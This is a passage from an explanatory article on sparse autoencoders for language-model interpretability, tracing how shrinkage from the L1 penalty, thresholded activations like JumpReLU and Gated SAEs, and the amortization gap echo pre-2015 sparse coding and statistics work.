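# What language-model interpretability rediscovered from early sparse autoencoder research

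## Sparse autoencoders before 2015 and after 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a list of numbers with a few active hidden units, then reconstructs the list from them. The idea grew out of research on images and vision in the 1990s and 2000s. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs mainly to explain what happens inside large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

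A language model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, called activations, and transforms that vector layer by layer. The individual numbers mean little to a person, but a sparse autoencoder splits the vector into parts that a person may be able to name, such as "this text is in Arabic script".

Within about two years, this work ran into five problems: activations biased toward zero, an encoder too weak to find the best code, units that never fire, no principled way to set the sparsity level, and comparisons that left out simple baselines. Versions of all five had already appeared in work published before 2015.

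### Sparse coding

The older method is sparse coding. It assumes that each input, such as a small patch of a photograph, is a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set. The set is called the dictionary, and the list of weights for one input is called its code. The algorithm learns both from data.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set this up as an optimization problem. Write x for the input, D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, and a for the code. The aim is to find the dictionary and the codes that make the following cost as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

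‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity cost, which rises when activity spreads over many coefficients. The constant λ sets the weight of the sparsity cost relative to the reconstruction error, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three functions for S, including log(1 + x²) and |x|, and got qualitatively similar results with each.

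With the absolute value, the second term becomes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The aim is usually to reduce L0, the number of nonzero coefficients. But L0 is flat almost everywhere and jumps at zero, so gradient descent can't use it, and finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general). L1 has a usable slope and still favors few active features. The codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but their absolute coefficients sum to 1 and 1.42, so L1 penalizes the second more. Unlike L0, L1 also penalizes large coefficients more than small ones, which causes shrinkage.

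Training could lower the sparsity penalty just by lengthening the dictionary directions and shrinking the coefficients in proportion, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Every version therefore needs a rule for the length of the directions. Olshausen and Field rescaled each direction during training to keep the variance of the coefficients equal, and the SAEs of 2023 fix each direction at length one.

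During training, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed while it searches for the best code for each image patch, then adjusts the dictionary slightly after every 100 patches to reduce the remaining error. The search is called per-sample inference because it runs a separate optimization for each input. It repeatedly updates each coefficient, which rises with the match between its direction and the image, falls by the amount that other active directions already account for, and is pushed toward zero by the sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field stopped the search when the cost function changed by less than 1%.

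Olshausen and Field trained 192 dictionary directions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the directions had become small, oriented, edge-like patterns at several scales, much like those that simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and were mostly unlike those that known cells respond to. The results led to a theory of vision in which preserving information and keeping the code sparse were together enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells.

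Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, and the same input can be written in many ways. The sparsity penalty selects a representation that uses only the directions the input needs.

### The same decoder with a one-pass encoder

An SAE keeps the learned dictionary and replaces the search with a single formula. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form, here in the same letters as above:

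Encoder: a = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Da + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, averaged over the training data

The encoder subtracts an offset c from the input, measures how well the result matches each row of the weight matrix W, and adds a bias b for each unit. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so a unit is inactive if its match is too weak. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its direction in the dictionary D, sums the results and adds c back. Gradient descent trains W, D, b and c together.

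Apart from the offset, the decoder is the same as in sparse coding, and the loss is the 1996 objective with the absolute value for S. The coefficients, however, can never be negative. The larger difference is that the encoder computes all the coefficients at once, without repeated adjustments that lower one feature's coefficient in favor of another's. Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as an amortized approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms, meaning that the search happens once, during training, and each new input then takes a single pass.

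Another variant drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. Researchers choose L0 in advance in a k-sparse network, whereas with an L1 penalty it varies from input to input and they report its average.

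Before 2015, researchers usually used sparse autoencoders and sparse coding for image recognition. They trained a model on unlabelled images, used the codes as input to a classifier, and checked whether accuracy improved. Neuroscientists wanted to model the visual cortex. Other researchers wanted faster sparse coding, so they trained encoders to predict in one pass the code that a slow search would find. These groups could check their results against classification accuracy, recordings from real neurons, or the output of the slow search, respectively.

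Explaining a language model offers no such check. Bricken and colleagues looked for one easily measured number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they inspected the features by eye, counted how often they fired, measured reconstruction error and used toy problems with known answers.

### Why more features than dimensions

The case for using an overcomplete dictionary on a language model rests on superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store information. A neuron, which is a single entry in the activation vector, would be the natural unit for explaining a network, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained this by supposing that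 a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. ("Feature" here means a property that the network itself represents; the features of an SAE are learned guesses at these.) They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, no longer at right angles. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues said that the idea was not new, citing compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience,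 and that it was very unclear what their toy results implied for real networks. If the hypothesis does hold for language models, an overcomplete dictionary can recover all their features, but principal components analysis cannot, because it finds at most one direction per dimension.

### The quiet years and the word-embedding bridge

After 2012, researchers lost their main reason for learning sparse image features, which was to improve classifiers. That year, a deep network trained directly on labelled photographs won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers increasingly skipped the separate stage of unsupervised feature learning. Sparse coding continued in signal processing and neuroscience, but work on using it to build better classifiers dwindled.

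Sparse coding was also applied to word embeddings, which assign each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui et al., 2015) applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to embeddings that had already been trained. This turned 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a widely used embedding, into 3,000-dimensional vectors in which 91% of the entries were zero.

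To test whether people could interpret the new dimensions, Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges sets of five words. Four of the words scored highest on one dimension, and the fifth, the intruder, scored low on it. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% of the time with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The top words were "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval" on one original dimension and "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief" on one sparse dimension. The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average on the benchmark tasks, and outperformed two ways of simplifying the originals that take less computation.

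By 2017, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues) had already done the same job with an autoencoder, training a k-sparse network on GloVe and word2vec embeddings. In a large human evaluation, people found the resulting dimensions much more interpretable than the originals. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) identifies the design as Makhzani and Frey's, linking *SPINE* to the earlier research.

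A word embedding gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, while a language model's activations change with the surrounding text. An embedding therefore supplies only one training vector per word in the vocabulary, but a language model can supply billions. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, though they used fewer directions than dimensions.

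### The first two reports on language models

Late in 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report on using SAEs to undo superposition. They began with artificial data, so they knew which directions the SAE should find. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about five of them. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on only these sums. To score the result, they matched each true direction to the closest one in the learned dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

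The researchers were somewhat surprised that the SAE recovered the directions almost completely when the L1 coefficient was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still worked.

The language-model half of the report went less well. The model was a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, and the largest dictionaries had 102,400 features. The three researchers had no true directions to compare against, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that those that had found the right features should agree. The average similarity never rose above about 0.4. They also estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features, but described the evidence as very weak. Sharkey later regretted publishing this figure because readers made too much of it. In a short follow-up, they attributed most of the trouble to not training the SAEs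 for long enough.

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their report in October 2023. They used a simpler model and far more data, training SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a single-layer transformer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the detailed analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features.

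One feature from that run responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic in the same way; the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its SAE contained a feature whose activations correlated with those of the first feature at 0.91. They acknowledge that they hand-picked this example because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically.

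"Towards Monosemanticity" reports that its team tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE, partly because an SAE can easily handle billions of data points. The team also worried that a stronger search might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. The paper credits Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while its own team still considered them one option among several.

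### From 2024 to 2026

Researchers then scaled up SAEs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2024 Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4, then among the companies' main commercial models. Anthropic's SAE included a feature for sycophantic praise, and OpenAI's included one for the idea that humans have flaws. Google DeepMind and others did similar work on open-weight models.

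In 2026 researchers use SAEs to work out which concepts a model represents, to steer its output by changing feature activations, and to inform its training. Shu and colleagues catalogued these uses in 2025. Researchers are less confident in SAEs than they were in 2023, because simple baselines have done as well on some of these tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field learn a sparse code for natural images |
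| 1997 | Olshausen and Field study overcomplete dictionaries |
| 2000s to 2012 | Researchers use sparse coding and SAEs to learn features for image classifiers |
| After 2012 | Networks trained directly on labels displace that use |
| 2013 | Makhzani and Frey propose the k-sparse autoencoder |
| 2015 | Faruqui and colleagues apply sparse coding to word embeddings |
| 2017 | Subramanian and colleagues apply a k-sparse autoencoder to word embeddings |
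| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy networks |
| Late 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge test SAEs on toy data and a small transformer |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues report interpretable features in a one-layer transformer |
| 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 |
| 2026 | SAEs remain in use, with their advantage over simpler methods in dispute |

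### Anticipated, carried over, rediscovered

Separate terms are useful because a later finding may resemble an earlier one for several reasons. A finding is *anticipated* if earlier work stated it, whether or not later researchers read that work. It is *carried over* if later researchers knowingly took it from the earlier work. The k-sparse autoencoder is a clear case, because Gao and colleagues name Makhzani and Frey in their abstract. A finding is *rediscovered* if later researchers arrived at it again without visible use of the earlier work.

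That last definition includes the word "visible" because a missing citation does not prove ignorance. Authors cut references for space, and they learn standard results from courses and colleagues and stop associating them with a source. Much of the early work on SAEs for language models also appeared in informal posts, where nobody expects a full bibliography. Some contact between researchers leaves little trace. For example, Bricken and colleagues thank Bruno Olshausen, co-author of the 1996 paper, for comments on their work, but the acknowledgment doesn't include what he told them. A researcher can also cite a classic paper for its general idea without having read the part that describes the difficulty, so a citation does not prove knowledge of that difficulty. Whether a result counts as rediscovered therefore depends on the written record, and the researchers may have known about the earlier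 work.

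## The L1 penalty makes active features too small

An L1 penalty makes active features smaller than an accurate reconstruction requires. This bias is called shrinkage, or feature suppression by some researchers. Statisticians described it in 1996 and developed several remedies well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

### The calculation for one feature

Suppose that the dictionary has a single direction of length one and that an input has strength x along it. The best activation f is the nonnegative number that minimizes

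(x − f)² + λf

The slope of this cost with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the slope is already positive at f = 0, so any activation would add more penalty than it removes error, and the best value is zero. One formula covers both cases:

f = max(0, x − λ/2)

With λ = 1, the formula subtracts 0.5 from every strength and stops at zero.

| True strength x | Best activation f | Share lost |
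|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

For x = 1, the accurate answer f = 1 has no error but a penalty of 1. The answer f = 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Every active feature loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share and the weakest disappear. Shrinking the surviving features doesn't increase sparsity, since activations of 2.5 and 3 count equally toward L0.

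In a larger dictionary, the same calculation holds for each active feature separately if their directions are at right angles. Overlap between the directions changes how much each feature loses. For example, two active features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 each lose λ/3, because their shortfalls add along the part they share and so cause more reconstruction error.

### What statisticians already knew

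The statistician Robert Tibshirani published the Lasso in 1996, the same year as Olshausen and Field's first sparse-coding paper. The Lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and its name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The penalty selects predictors by setting some coefficients to exactly zero, and it shrinks the rest. Finding the sparse code for one input is the same problem, with the dictionary directions as the predictors. When the predictors are at right angles and have length one, the Lasso applies the formula above, extended to negative values, to each coefficient. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

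One remedy is refitting, in which the Lasso chooses which coefficients are nonzero and ordinary least squares then re-estimates them without a penalty. In the example, refitting raises the coefficients from 2.5 to 3 and from 0.5 to 1, but the feature with strength 0.4 stays at zero because the first stage removed it. Alexandre Belloni and Victor Chernozhukov studied this procedure in 2009. Gao and colleagues find the same idea in k-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, and in the "relaxed Lasso" of 2007.

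Another remedy is hard thresholding, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a cutoff and otherwise sets it to zero. This rule follows from an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed λ to the loss for each active feature. The best choice is then f = x when x² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. The disadvantage is that a tiny change in the input near the cutoff can switch a feature from zero to a substantial value. Soft thresholding has no such jump, and with a fixed dictionary, every local minimum of the L1 problem is a global minimum. Researchers therefore had good reason to use L1 even though they knew about the bias.

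Spike-and-slab models give each feature two separate variables, a binary "spike" that determines whether the feature is active and a real-valued "slab" that determines how strongly. *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) describes a version for learning image features, which multiplies each spike by its slab and uses the products as the coefficients of the dictionary directions. The spike alone determines how often a feature is active, so a rare feature can still be strong when it is active.

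*Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) had already compared spike-and-slab models with L1 methods. It lists avoiding unnecessary shrinkage as one of their advantages, and reports that they can outperform L1 methods at modelling unlabelled data. However, its spike-and-slab model estimates the codes with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples and is far slower than a single encoder pass.

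### One unit with two jobs

These remedies all concern sparse coding or regression, where a search finds the coefficients. In *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) found a related problem in autoencoders through the biases of hidden units, which tend to become large and negative during training. They demonstrated this tendency on small patches of color photographs with two kinds of autoencoder, neither of which used an L1 penalty. One learned to reconstruct images from corrupted copies, and the other (a contractive autoencoder) penalized activations that change quickly with the input.

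Their explanation was that each hidden unit has two roles. It determines whether its weight vector is used in the reconstruction, and it sets the coefficient for that vector. A negative bias helps with the first role by keeping the unit off unless its weight vector matches the input strongly, but it also lowers the coefficient whenever the unit is on. A ReLU unit with a weight of one and a bias of −0.5 turns inputs of 3, 1 and 0.4 into 2.5, 0.5 and 0, as the L1 penalty did above.

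Konda and colleagues were mainly concerned with what this does to learning. Their autoencoders used the same weights for encoding and decoding. If the columns of W are the weight vectors of the active units, the reconstruction is

WWᵀx + Wb

Without the bias b, orthonormal active vectors can reproduce every input in the space they span. Adding the bias shifts the reconstruction by a constant amount, so these vectors are no longer the best solution.

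If a single unit has a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, every reconstruction is 0.5 too small. Training can compensate by increasing the weight, but with a weight of 1.2 the reconstruction becomes 1.2(1.2x − 0.5), which is correct only when x is about 1.36. An input of 1 is reconstructed as 0.84, and an input of 3 as 3.72. The unit now represents one point along its direction instead of the whole line. Konda and colleagues concluded that an autoencoder with negative biases behaves much like a clustering algorithm, which is a disadvantage when the data vary in many independent ways.

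Their solution was to separate the two jobs. A yes-or-no test decides whether a unit takes part, and the coefficient is simply the match between the weight vector and the input, with no bias. Writing z for that match and θ for the threshold, the activation is

z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

They named this function "truncated rectified", or TRec, and noted that it is a form of hard thresholding and resembles a spike-and-slab model without the probabilities. A two-sided version, TLin, also lets strongly negative values through. They trained only to minimize squared reconstruction error, since the threshold already limited how many units could be active. Most experiments used a threshold of 1.0 for every unit, which they thought was unlikely to be optimal. After training, they replaced the thresholded function with an ordinary ReLU without a bias, because earlier studies had found that sparse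 codes can make classification worse.

The benefit was larger for video than for still images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, a classifier built on TRec features and then fine-tuned reached 64.1% accuracy, a negligible improvement on the 63.9% for one built on a contractive autoencoder. Both beat the previous best result for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing 12 kinds of human action, TRec reached an average precision of 50.4 and TLin 49.8, compared with 45.2 for the contractive autoencoder and 41.0 for k-means clustering. This fits the theory, since video varies in more ways than still images.

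None of these experiments tested whether the activations had the right size. Konda and colleagues judged features by how well they supported classification, and the final codes were no longer very sparse once the threshold was removed. They identified the conflict between selecting features and measuring their strength ten years before interpretability researchers took it up, but their method would have needed changes before anyone could use it to explain a language model.

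### Rescaling a trained SAE

In language-model research, the problem first appeared as a loss of accuracy. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, with an SAE's reconstructions. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In a 2024 forum post, *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey attributed part of such losses to shrinkage.

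They derived the one-feature formula in a slightly different form. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so an L1 coefficient of c shrinks each active feature by cd/2. In their experiments, c was 0.002 and d was 512, so the shrinkage was about 0.51. In an appendix, they identified the effect as Lasso shrinkage and the remedy as Belloni and Chernozhukov's refitting.

To measure the effect, Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of its input. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the input's length in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last. These figures somewhat overstate shrinkage, because any SAE that misses part of its input tends to produce a shorter vector, even if its activations are unbiased. For example, an unbiased SAE that leaves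 20% of the squared length unexplained produces reconstructions about 89% as long as its inputs.

Wright and Sharkey repaired a trained SAE by giving each feature a scaling factor, then training the scaling factors and the decoder a little longer without the sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder because training it made many more features active. Averaged over the layers, the repair reduced the squared error by 9% and recovered 24% of the lost perplexity. Training the scaling factors alone gave 6% and 16%.

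The one-feature formula predicts that how much the penalty shrinks a feature does not depend on how often the feature is active, because a rare feature contributes its error and its penalty equally rarely. But in layer 5, fine-tuning enlarged frequent features more than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between log frequency and the scaling. Features that activated more weakly needed more correction, as the formula predicts. Wright and Sharkey had no explanation for the effect of frequency, so the formula for an isolated feature is at best a partial account of a real SAE.

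Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adopted the repair in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They restated the cd/2 formula and fine-tuned the decoders and scaling factors of SAEs trained on GPT-2, again with the encoder frozen.

### Gated SAEs

Fine-tuning corrects the activations after the penalty has already influenced training. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to limit what the penalty affected from the start of training. They observed in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's encoder both detects which features are active and estimates their magnitudes, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Konda and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between selecting and representing.

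A Gated SAE computes the two parts separately and multiplies them:

a = 1[W₁(x − c) + b₁ > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W₂(x − c) + b₂)

As before, x is the input, c the offset and a the code. The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each feature whose expression in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The second factor estimates the magnitudes, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The rows of W₂ point in the same directions as the rows of W₁ and differ only in length, so the design adds two numbers per feature instead of doubling the size of the encoder.

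The gate is a step function, so gradient descent cannot train it directly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the expression inside the brackets. They also added a third term to the loss, which measures how well those values reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term trains the gate to detect useful features, and freezing the copy prevents the term from changing the dictionary. Performance fell when they unfroze the copy.

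"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" measures shrinkage by the single factor by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimize the squared error, which is a better measure than their length. The factor is 1 for an unbiased SAE, even an imperfect one, and below 1 if there is shrinkage. On a one-layer model, it was about 1 for Gated SAEs. For ordinary SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as the L1 coefficient rose.

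The team also tested Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Because a training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features. In typical settings, the Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. Raters who did not know which SAE a feature came from scored the Gated features 0.13 points higher for interpretability on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

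### JumpReLU and its 2014 counterpart

The two halves of a Gated SAE share their directions, so the encoder is equivalent to a single layer with an activation function called JumpReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., July 2024) used that function directly. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. This is also the definition of TRec, as the paper acknowledges.

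They explain that a separate threshold improves on ReLU because it can remove false activations without changing true ones. When a feature is absent, the encoder's value for it is usually low but not always negative, so a ReLU lets some false activations through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also subtracts the same amount from every true activation.

| | TRec autoencoder (2014) | JumpReLU SAE (2024) |
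|---|---|---|
| Activation | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 |
| Value z | Match with the weight vector, no bias | Match with the weight vector plus a learned bias |
| Threshold θ | Usually 1.0 for every unit | Learned separately for each feature |
| Training loss | Squared error | Squared error plus λ times L0 |
| Gradient for the threshold | None | Straight-through estimator |
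| Encoder and decoder weights | The same | Separate |
| Threshold after training | Removed | Kept |
| Data | Images and video | Language-model activations |
| Main test | Classification | Reconstruction at a given L0 |

The most important difference is how the threshold is set. An L0 penalty has no usable slope for a single input, but the loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising the threshold always removes a few activations that were just above it. Removing each one increases the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by λ. The best threshold balances these two effects. For the single feature in the earlier example, it is √λ, the cutoff for hard thresholding.

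Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimated this slope from only the inputs for which a feature's value fell within a narrow window around its threshold. Inside the window, the training program replaces the true slope of the step with an artificial one, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so reconstruction error alone trains the encoder's weights and the dictionary, as it did in the TRec autoencoder.

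Keeping the threshold after training also matters more for interpretation than it did for image recognition. A classifier can ignore many faint activations or even benefit from them, but a person working out what a feature represents would have to treat each one as a possible example of the feature's meaning.

The researchers compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on 8 billion tokens. At every level of sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, and at least as accurately as k-sparse SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Five people rated 405 features and found the three designs similarly interpretable. JumpReLU SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total. The paper describes JumpReLU SAEs as a mild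 improvement on existing methods.

### Other ways to reduce the bias

Strong features shrink less if the penalty flattens as activations grow. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replaced the sum of the activations with the sum of fᵖ, and reduced p from 1 to 0.2 during training. This penalty flattens whenever p is below 1. With p = 0.5, for example, its slope is 1 at an activation of 0.25 but only 0.25 at an activation of 4.

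Training began with the ordinary L1 penalty because starting with a low p can trap it in a poor solution. The procedure is adapted from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, so this report counts it as carried over. On small models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello, it performed about as well as Gated SAEs and needed less computation. Olshausen and Field's 1996 penalty, log(1 + x²), also flattens for large coefficients.

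Researchers still use these remedies in 2026. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, gives shrinkage as its reason for choosing a k-sparse SAE. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) extended the Gated SAE so that one feature can be positive or negative. Its activation is zero in a band around zero, and the thresholds do not reduce values outside the band. The symmetrical form they recommend has nearly the same shape as TLin from 2014, but they train the gate separately and keep the threshold after training. Their SAEs had half as many features as an ordinary Gated SAE, with an average of 64 active, and explained almost as much variance or slightly more in all six comparisons.

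### How much of the harm is shrinkage?

Gated SAEs removed shrinkage and reconstructed activations better, but removing shrinkage did not necessarily cause the better reconstruction. To test this, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took an ordinary SAE trained on the one-layer model and froze its encoder and decoder directions. They trained only a scale and a shift for each feature's magnitude, without changing which features were active. This eliminated the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. They concluded that most of the benefit came from learning better directions.

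The result limits what SAE researchers could have learned from the Lasso. In regression the predictors are part of the data, so an L1 penalty can distort only the coefficients. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder under the penalty, which can make both worse in ways that later rescaling won't repair. Anyone who had known the 1996 result and only refitted the magnitudes would have gained little. Wright and Sharkey's results are consistent with this, since their fine-tuning restored much of the missing length but removed only 9% of the squared error. Konda and colleagues came closer to the larger problem, because their argument concerned which weights a network learns when the same unit has to both select and measure. But they had no experiment that separated the two effects.

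Better selection of active features may account for some of the improvement that the Gated SAE paper attributes to better directions. The frozen SAE also kept its faint activations, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction, and the paper acknowledges that pruning them might close part of the gap. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that it was sometimes more efficient to train with a weak L1 penalty and apply a threshold afterwards than to train with a stronger penalty.

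Gao and colleagues also ran the encoder of a trained SAE, recorded which features were active, and adjusted only those activations to minimize squared error, keeping them nonnegative and the decoder fixed. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the activations rose on average, as expected if the penalty had made them too small. In k-sparse SAEs, they did not generally rise or fall. This refitting improved both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them.

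Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this test in July 2026 and found a much larger effect. Refitting removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's squared error and raised the values of its active features by 22.5% on average. For the k-sparse SAE, refitting removed 64.8% of the error and lowered the average activation by only 0.05%.

These figures come from a toy model, not a language model. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. The SAEs had 128 features to describe the network's eight-dimensional activations. The test used 5,000 held-out activations and SAEs with about four features active at a time. Each artificial feature was present 5% of the time, so an input contained on average only 1.1 of the 22 that the network represented. Four adjustable activations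 are usually more than enough to fit such a simple input, so a large reduction in error is easy to achieve.

The k-sparse result also suggests that the 91% isn't a measure of shrinkage. That SAE had no L1 penalty and no overall bias in its activations, yet refitting still removed almost two-thirds of its error. Much of the improvement must therefore come from correcting individual activations that the encoder had set too high or too low. The 22.5% rise is better evidence of shrinkage because it is a consistent shift in one direction, and the k-sparse SAE shows no similar shift.

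## One encoder pass cannot always find the best code

The directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so the best value of one coefficient depends on the others. Per-sample inference accounts for this by adjusting the coefficients repeatedly, but an SAE's encoder computes them in a single pass. Researchers call the resulting loss in code quality the amortization gap, and they were already measuring it in 2008, before the field used that name.

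### Iterative thresholding

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is one of the simplest of these searches. It keeps the dictionary D fixed and looks for the code a that minimizes ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁. For nonnegative codes, it starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the dictionary by the current code to get a reconstruction, Da.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the input. This leaves the residual, the part of the input that the code does not yet explain.
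3. Measure the match between the residual and each direction, divide it by a constant L, and add the result to that direction's coefficient.
4. Subtract λ/(2L) from every coefficient and replace negative values with zero.

The constant L keeps the steps small, and the search converges if L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Step 4 applies the soft thresholding of the Lasso a little at a time.

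Suppose that two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, that the input equals the first direction, and that λ is 0.2. The best code is 0.9 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because the first direction explains the whole input and the penalty shrinks its coefficient by 0.1. But the input also has a match of 0.8 with the second direction, so the search begins by activating both. With L = 1.8, it proceeds as follows:

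| Step | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 |

After the first step, the residual matches the first direction better than the second. The first coefficient therefore grows, while the penalty gradually shrinks the second toward zero. This competition is called explaining away.

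A one-pass encoder has no such competition. If its weights equal the dictionary directions and its biases are −0.1, it returns 0.9 and 0.7, and the reconstruction is about 1.5 times as long as the input. Biases of −0.8 would turn the second feature off but leave the first at only 0.2. Training can find better weights, and with two features in two dimensions it can find weights that recover the code exactly. With more features than dimensions, no weights can do this for every sparse code.

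### Encoders trained to imitate the search

Search is slow for object recognition, because a program needs a code for every patch of every image. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, added an encoder to the sparse coding objective and called the method predictive sparse decomposition. In the notation used here, the cost is

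‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + α‖a − F(x)‖²

F(x), the encoder's prediction of the code, is computed with a linear map, a smooth squashing function (tanh) and a scaling factor for each unit. For each training patch, the algorithm searches for the code that minimizes the whole expression, then slightly adjusts the dictionary and the encoder. The third term trains the encoder to predict the code and steers the search toward codes that an encoder can predict. After training, the encoder can predict codes without the search.

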